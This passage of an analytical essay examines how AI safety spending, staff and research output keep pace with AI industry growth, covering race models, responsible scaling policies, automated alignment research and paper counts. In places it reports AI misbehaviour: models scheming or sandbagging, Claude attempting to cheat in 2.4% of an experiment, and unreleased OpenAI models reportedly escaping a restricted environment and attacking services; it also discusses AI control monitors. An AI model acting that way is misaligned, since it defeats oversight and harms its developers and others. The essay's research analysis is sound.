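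In Gan's model of the race, faster racing cancels only part of the gain from better safety research. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their speed. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, and the probability falls only to 66%. For larger improvements too, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. If a rule forces every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the probability falls to 54%. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4%. The 54% is probably too pessimistic, because the companies in that case put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers, which no real business could afford.

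Whether richer companies are safer may also depend on how many are competing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they still race. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it might as well try to win.

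The effect of extra money depends on the same cutoff. Bigger budgets can lower the risk of catastrophe in a market with few firms, because firms put some of the money into safety, but they raise the risk in a crowded market. Growth in the industry's wealth could therefore make catastrophe less likely while two or three developers are at the frontier and more likely once there are many.

### What society would choose to spend

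Jones asked how much the United States should spend if somebody were choosing for everyone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive in the next 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5 to 10% of income every year, before allowing for how well the spending works. Jones's formula for the best level of spending is

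safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life give 1.8%.

The full model gives much larger numbers. Jones's baseline assumes a one-off extinction risk of 1% at the end of a decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65% of them, and the average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. In 33% the optimal amount was zero, typically because the risk was very small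 or money did little to reduce it. These results count only people alive today. Giving weight to an equal number of future people raises the share of simulations that justify spending at least 1% from 65% to 84%.

Jones compares this with Covid. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their own economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison is good evidence that people highly value staying alive, but it has the same weakness as the health care evidence, because people who avoided restaurants in 2020 were largely protecting themselves.

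Jones's 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year, and 6% of its R&D compute goes to safety. Applying that share to all of its compute spending gives $2.4 billion, which is an overestimate. Ten such companies would spend $24 billion, less than a tenth of Jones's figure, and salaries are unlikely to make up the difference.

The public-goods argument predicts a gap this large, but the gap doesn't prove that commercial competition is the cause. No government has come close to spending $290 billion a year on AI safety either. The field also may not be able to use so much money well, in which case Jones's assumptions about effectiveness are too optimistic.

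### Promises under pressure

A company can try to protect safety from competition by making promises in advance. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Such a promise makes safety spending grow with capability, because the company can't launch its next product until it finishes the safety work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

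Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the second, more demanding list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes this to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so it loosened the promise in anticipation of the pressure.

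In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, its tests for dangerous capabilities were ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call the risk low, but the results were not strong enough to persuade other companies or governments that the risk was high. Second, some of the strongest safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Third, governments had moved slowly. Anthropic describes getting them to engage with AI safety as "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable", which is a problem for the view that fear will produce a response by itself.

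The revision also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review it. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are not hard commitments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A company that wants to keep building can conveniently use its competitors as an excuse, though the race models suggest that the competitive pressure could also be real.

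Anthropic was not alone. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. These are the grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July:

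| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

The grades are a rough guide. Several reviewers are prominent advocates of action on AI risk, and the evidence is mostly what companies publish about themselves. The four lowest-scoring companies are the four that didn't answer the institute's survey, so it is hard to tell poor safety from poor disclosure. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own controls. None of this much affects the finding about pause commitments, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new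 ones.

In late September 2026, five large AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. That should create some safety jobs. But Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI, so each still gains as much from speeding up as before.

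### Why rivals might hold back

Competition doesn't always push safety to the minimum, because a leader far enough ahead can be careful without losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is completely safe once its lead exceeds e. Jensen and colleagues found that giving one company cheap enough compute makes a disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. Their result assumes the winner's prize is fixed. A company that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might use its advantage to build that instead. Smaller advantages can make a disaster more likely, even when they go to a company that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals, because the rivals neglect safety to keep up.

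Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a race game in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, while those who had fallen behind kept making them. Players were also more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. These results fit the models, although a game is very different from decision-making at a company.

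Rivals also share an interest in avoiding disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of it. The firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. A visible rise in danger could therefore slow the race without government intervention. But restraint in this model gives safety researchers only more time, not more money, because the rate of safety progress is fixed.

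Fudenberg and Koh also found that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals usually makes things worse. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions only once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep adjusting. Those firms can punish a rival they see speeding up, which makes speeding up less attractive.

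Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) argue in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may even wait so that it can learn from its rivals' mistakes. One company's restraint can also slow others. When one of the three companies in Gan's model almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of compute. But limiting one company achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that comes from applying the same limit to all three.

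Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons are the best real example of a promise that was kept. The 2023 policy required stronger protections once models might help people with modest resources and expertise make such weapons. Anthropic developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, switched on the full set of protections in May 2025 without waiting for a common rule, and has kept improving them. Some other companies then introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic describes the cost to its business as reasonable but warns that the cost of the safeguards more capable models will need may not be.

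## The view that AI systems will do much of the safety work

Training a new safety researcher takes years, while a developer with a capable model can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the chips. If those copies can do safety research, safety labour will grow with AI capability and compute even when few people join the field, and a shortage of human researchers will matter much less. How much safety labour grows depends on how good the models are at safety research and whether companies decide to use them for it.

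### From OpenAI's plan to Carlsmith's feedback loops

In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that OpenAI would try to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Alignment research is the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI planned to have many copies of this researcher work out how to align systems far more capable than themselves, and pledged 20% of its compute to the project. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike went to Anthropic, which has since published several experiments in automating alignment research.

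The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already handle safely to improve safety, so they can then handle more capable AI and use it for further safety work. That work could include alignment research, monitoring other AI systems, forecasting risks and proving that software is secure. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or slow it down, for instance by helping rivals verify an agreement. If AI labour speeds up capability research while safety research is limited by the speed of human work, Carlsmith expects disaster unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy or developers hold back a great deal.

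AI progress feeds back into safety research less automatically than into capability research. A company that wants a better model will use its best AI to build it without anyone having to campaign for this. Safety researchers get some of the benefit automatically, because the same coding agents write code for them too. But running thousands of agents on safety research uses chips that could be used to improve the next product. AI labour therefore makes safety research less limited by staff and more limited by compute, and a company's reasons for underspending on safety are also reasons to give it too little compute.

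### What has to go right

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith takes as the goal what Leike had called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, because anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align this weaker system. People expect superintelligence to be built in a similar way, with humans building AI that does capability research and that AI doing most of the rest.

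The AI has to be capable enough to do the research, which Carlsmith expects to happen before a catastrophe, since an AI able to escape human control should also be able to do expert-level alignment research. Getting it to do that research well may still be hard. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and a company may not bother with the tedious work of adapting a model to a particular job. People may also be unable to tell whether the model's research is good. Or the model may be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues power and either sabotages the research or pretends to be worse at it than it is.

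A company could overcome all of these obstacles and still use its automated researchers too little. Carlsmith considers a lack of time, compute, staff or money an extremely serious problem and offers no clever solution to it. He thinks the best time to slow down is when AI can transform safety work but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions around it. In his view, a pause then would achieve more than an earlier one because the AI would keep doing safety work during it. He concedes that a plan to race toward dangerous capabilities and slow down at the last moment deserves suspicion.

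As Carlsmith understands them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, think AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment, and that people will need to enhance human intelligence first. That would require a long pause. If they are right, the growth of AI labour adds very little to the safety research that matters.

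### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude rater placed it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

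Claude may overestimate its own role. But if Anthropic applied the same method to both months, that bias alone would hardly explain such a steep rise since February. The bigger limitation is that the 26% covers all AI R&D, so it doesn't show how much safety research Claude led.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of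 analysing the benchmark scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

The acceleration is less certain from public data alone. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

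Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers cannot check much of what METR says. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split would have helped to show whether safety research is getting much of this new labour.

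### Agents that do alignment research

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents looked for ways to make a weak model a good supervisor for a stronger one. OpenAI introduced this problem in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The score is 0% if the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Agents running on Claude proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

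A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults in AI models to fix, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and tried to improve its scores on public safety benchmarks while preserving its general ability. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, to audits over several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

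The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The researchers had at most eight hours each, which is little time for research, so the comparison measures speed more than the best that people can do. Claude tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026).

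Some safety work could have a stricter check than a benchmark. Carlsmith suggests that AI could make the world's computers much more secure by formally verifying enough of their code. In formal verification, somebody states a property that a program should have and writes a proof of it, and a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. A proof might show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It would guarantee nothing about larger inputs, and people would still have to judge whether this was the right property to prove. More secure software would make it harder for criminals or an escaped AI to take over computers. But nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its operators" as a theorem, so such proofs can't replace alignment research.

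### Work that nobody can easily check

The agents in Anthropic's two experiments were given a score to improve, but agents do much worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

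Designing tests for dangerous behaviour is a large part of safety work, and models did badly at a similar task in METR's latest measurements. Those measurements, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that rely heavily on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

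According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Part of the cause is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for success. This works well where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but less well where success is vague or slow to appear.

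Many tasks in capability research can be scored. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Much safety research has no comparable score. For example, after a new training method, testers may no longer catch a model lying, either because it has become honest or because it has become better at hiding its lies.

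Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people evaluate reasonably well without a single metric. Conceptual alignment research is harder to evaluate, since people mainly have to judge it by thinking about it, and experts disagree even about which existing work is good. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. Companies also have commercial reasons to work on this problem, since they want AI to do many other jobs that are hard to check. But their solutions might arrive after automated capability research has used up most of the available time.

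Models' judgement may be improving too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for the next step. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the results are evidence of a trend but don't show that models have better judgement than its staff.

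### Whether capability research gains more

The parts of a project that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a safety project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days of the work ten times as fast but can't speed up the other 20. The project would then take 8 + 20 = 28 days, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

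| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share runs 10 times as fast | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If AI can speed up 95% of capability research but only 80% of safety research, capability research gains almost twice as much from the same model. Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's coding gains, though some colleagues disagree with the assumptions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop capability research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

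The figure of 3.6 slightly understates what one researcher can get done. If researchers do only the slow 20 days of work on each project, they can start a second project while the AI works on the first, and each can eventually complete five projects in the time that one used to take.

Safety research also has an advantage because it usually needs less compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, AI must be making researchers there much more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times, because research also needs chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so making labour ten times as fast makes research only √10, or 3.2, times as fast. If labour matters more in safety research, with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same tenfold boost makes safety research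 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as fast. Safety research would then gain as much as capability research even if AI made safety researchers only about 4.2 times as fast.

The exponent of 0.8 is only an illustration, and nobody has published separate speed-ups for safety and capability staff. But the calculation shows that safety research doesn't necessarily progress more slowly than capability research just because it is harder to automate. The calculation also assumes that compute stays fixed for both, and a company that gave all its new chips to capability research would undo the advantage.

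### Research by a model that may be misaligned

A misaligned model might not try to do good safety research. It could recommend a flawed safeguard, or train its successor to share its own goals. This sabotage could go unnoticed for much longer than sabotage of capability research, which would probably make the next system perform badly and lead somebody to investigate. According to IFP, copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July 2026 to break out of a restricted environment, take over an OpenAI computing cluster and attack outside services.

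Carlsmith replies that automated researchers don't have to be superintelligent. People would be checking work at about the level of a top human expert, and they could let the research proceed and step in when they found a problem. But people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, and similar evidence about an AI is harder to get. Carlsmith therefore wants people to evaluate both the research and the process that produced it, including how developers trained the model.

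A more cautious option is to automate only the work that is easy to check. Chen and colleagues consider it comparatively safe to automate fixes for their ten faults because a benchmark measures whether a fix works. They cite Bowkis and co-authors' argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks, where flawed human judgement lets errors through. This would leave the conceptual research to people, who would remain the bottleneck.

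Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed AI control, an approach for getting useful work out of a model even if it is working against its users. A developer might have a weaker but more trustworthy model inspect the stronger one's output for sabotage. Anthropic already monitors its own agents. One system checks actions before the agents carry them out, and IT之家 reports that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents mostly behave well, or that the system misses subtle sabotage.

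Cutting human checks also saves a larger share of a project's time as the other work gets faster. If the slow 20 days in the 100-day project are spent by people reviewing the AI's work, a company that halves the review finishes in 18 days instead of 28. When the project took 100 days, the same cut would have saved only a tenth of the time.

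## How many people work on AI safety and how much they publish

Headcount remains a natural measure of the field's size because people still choose the problems and judge the results, even where AI agents run the experiments. The fullest public count comes from Stephen McAleese, who estimated in 2022 that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety research and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) updates his figures to about 600 and 500. These estimates imply annual growth of 26% in technical staff, 71% in non-technical staff and 40% overall.

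### Why the growth rate is uncertain

McAleese lists every safety organisation he can find, with its founding year. He estimates each organisation's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, and calls the result "an intuitive guess". His trend lines for 2010 to 2025 show slower growth, at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

The trend lines cover a longer period, but they assume that every organisation has had its current headcount since it opened. Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety staff on the list, so the trend counts 30 people there in 2010, the year it was founded. When a commenter objected that the 2015 total of about 50 people was too high, McAleese agreed. Inflated totals for the early years make later growth look slower than it was.

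Here is what the same assumption does to the figures for 2022:

| Staff | 2022, as McAleese estimated then | 2022, from the 2025 list | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 386 | 600 | 26% or 16% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 294 | 500 | 71% or 19% |
| Total | 400 | 680 | 1,100 | 40% or 17% |

The third column adds up the current staff of every organisation on the 2025 list that was already active in 2022. As a count of 2022 staff, it is too high if those organisations have grown since, as many probably have. But the 2022 estimate was probably too low, because McAleese has since added organisations he had left out. These omissions affected the non-technical list most, so much of the 71% growth comes from lengthening the list. The real growth of the whole group was probably between 17% and 40% a year. If frontier developers' compute spending quadruples every year,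 that implies an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.24.

### Who is missing from the count

The list covers organisations that McAleese recognises as working on AI safety, which leaves out many people who do safety work elsewhere. It includes more than a dozen university groups but none at Tsinghua University, Georgia Tech or the Technical University of Munich. Each of those had authors on more than 300 AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *AI safety* page. (ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, is a data project at Georgetown University, and its definition of AI safety is very broad.)

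The figures for listed organisations are rough too. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had about 18 technical safety staff, while the list gives 10. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for it did work relevant to governing transformative AI.

McAleese's count may miss the most people inside AI companies. He counts teams that work full time on technical safety and judges their size partly from what they publish. He estimates 40 people at Anthropic and 25 at OpenAI, where he includes governance staff. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that about 373 people work on AI safety at four companies, around 200 of them at OpenAI. Some of the difference must come from the later date and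 a looser definition of a safety job, but an eightfold gap at OpenAI suggests that McAleese's list misses a lot of people.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years always went up, as if he discovered people only after they had been in the field for some time. Based on those revisions, the commenter thought McAleese might be undercounting current technical staff by 50 to 100%, which would put the true number for 2025 at 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from the constant-headcount assumption, so the commenter's correction is probably too large. As of spring 2026, nobody had published a reliable count of the whole field for that year.

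### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

In 2026, researchers had an AI model classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine-learning conferences. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
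| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row excludes NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences each year. The conferences have similar shares, so this shouldn't change the percentage much, though the full-year figure may be slightly higher if the trend continues.

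The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning work on misalignment and the dangers of frontier models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then put each safety paper into one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper. The researchers revised the instructions until they considered the classification fair, and published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others could look for mistakes. They did not report how often it agreed with human readers, and they say the border between safety and neighbouring topics such as hallucination is fuzzy. A paper's classification may also depend on its wording, since a paper whose abstract mentions catastrophic risk is more likely to be counted as safety than one that reports the same experiment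 without mentioning it.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, while the conference count found only 215 papers from 2019 to 2023. ETO used a broader definition and tried to include everything commonly linked to AI safety and security. Its *How we define AI safety* explains that staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology labelled articles by hand over several rounds, and ETO then built a classifier from their labels. Most of the gap comes from ETO searching the whole academic literature instead of three conferences, so the growth rates are a better comparison. ETO's total roughly quadrupled in five years, while the conference total rose elevenfold in four.

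ETO's count for the United States grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, or about 11% a year, compared with 365% for China over the same period. Someone using the broad definition could reasonably conclude that American safety research had grown rather slowly. The narrow definition seems better for catastrophic risks from advanced AI, because growth in research on loosely related kinds of reliability could hide the trend in research on those risks. But the narrow count starts from nine papers, so its early growth rates mean very little.

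### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Research takes months to write up and review, so 2024 is probably the first conference year to show most of the release's effect. The number of safety papers rose from 101 to 370 that year, and their share rose from 1.5% to 4.2%.

The number of preprints, which authors can post without waiting for review, rose sooner. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data project covering the field's history up to June 2026, searched the preprint server arXiv for safety topics and counted each paper once. It found 351 papers in 2021 and 427 in 2022, a rise of 22%. The count then more than doubled to 890 in 2023, and reached 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025.

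The field had also grown quickly before ChatGPT. *Understanding AI alignment research* found fewer than 20 new preprints and Alignment Forum posts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. The Alignment Forum is a website where alignment researchers post their work. The number of posts there grew much faster than the number of preprints, so the growth before ChatGPT was concentrated in a specialist community.

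Headcount has not accelerated similarly. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. If the 2017 figure was about 35, McAleese's numbers imply that headcount grew roughly 60% a year up to 2022 and 40% a year afterwards. The number of people added each year still rose, from about 70 to about 230.

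Some of the later growth looks like a response to AI's new prominence. About 440 people on McAleese's 2025 lists work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Of these, 135 work at the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), its US counterpart and the European AI Office, which governments set up after ChatGPT's release. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, though it also covers recent years more thoroughly. These organisations created new jobs, even if some went to people who had already worked in safety.

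The growth in papers is harder to interpret, because some papers counted as safety research have little to do with safety. RLHF, the method of training models on human ratings, began as safety research and is now the standard final step in training a commercial chatbot. Preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 43 in 2022 to 1,777 in 2025. That count would include, for example, a paper on using human ratings to improve a model's prose. If the project's safety total includes all the RLHF papers, they make up nearly half of it in 2025. Without them, the total would still have grown 5.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, rather than 8.9-fold.

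The conference count has less of this problem, because a model read each abstract and alignment training makes up only a fifth of the safety papers. But relabelling can also happen in other subfields. Adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them, also has many uses unrelated to catastrophic risk. It was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has since overtaken it.

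The researchers also looked for links between safety papers and a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link for 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, and in 2026 for 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could get. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to change the result. Most of the newer papers therefore come from outside the established safety community. Their authors could be new students, experienced researchers who have changed topic, or people who have changed only how they describe their work. The count doesn't follow individual authors, so the researchers can't tell these groups apart. The distinction matters because people who switch from capability research add to safety effort, even though the number of AI researchers stays the same, while people who only reword their abstracts don't.

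### How papers can outgrow staff and still trail spending

Safety's share of conference papers rose sixfold between 2022 and 2025, while safety headcount grew far more slowly than industry spending. These facts seem to conflict until one looks at the totals behind them:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending, recent pace | about 300% |
| Safety papers at the three conferences, 2022 to 2025 | 149% |
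| Safety preprints, 2022 to 2025 | 107% |
| Staff at safety organisations, 2022 to 2025 | 17% to 40% |
| All papers at the three conferences, 2022 to 2025 | 35% |

The total number of conference papers, which depends mostly on the number of researchers, grew by about 35% a year. Spending by frontier developers, which goes largely on chips, grew many times faster. A safety field growing at 40% a year would therefore keep or slightly increase its share of papers while falling further behind compute spending. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30 to 40% a year, so safety's share of researchers may have been fairly steady too.

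That explains a constant share of papers, but not a sixfold rise. These conferences had 0.16 safety papers for every technical FTE in McAleese's estimate in 2022, and 1.24 in 2025. Safety researchers are very unlikely to have become eight times as productive in three years, so most of the extra papers must come from people he doesn't count. Papers with links to safety organisations also grew more slowly than the rest, which supports this. They went from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, or about 63% a year, while the others more than doubled every year, from 4 to about 800. Conference papers also leave out the research that companies keep to themselves, including much of what they learn about making models more capable, so safety's share of published work probably overstates its share of all research.

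The papers from outside the safety community are some of the better evidence for automatic growth. Powerful language models gave academics an interesting subject and an obvious reason to study its dangers, and most of them seem to have done so without money from a safety funder. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of only 120 of the roughly 2,300 papers. Earlier donors may deserve some credit for developing the questions that academics now work on.

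But researchers who arrive this way choose topics that suit them. The conference papers include 657 on interpretability and only 9 on AI control, the study of how to get useful work from untrustworthy models. Another 5 are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Researchers also publish a lot of safety work outside conferences, as preprints, reports and blog posts, so the real imbalance may be smaller.

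## How much of their budgets and compute AI companies give to safety

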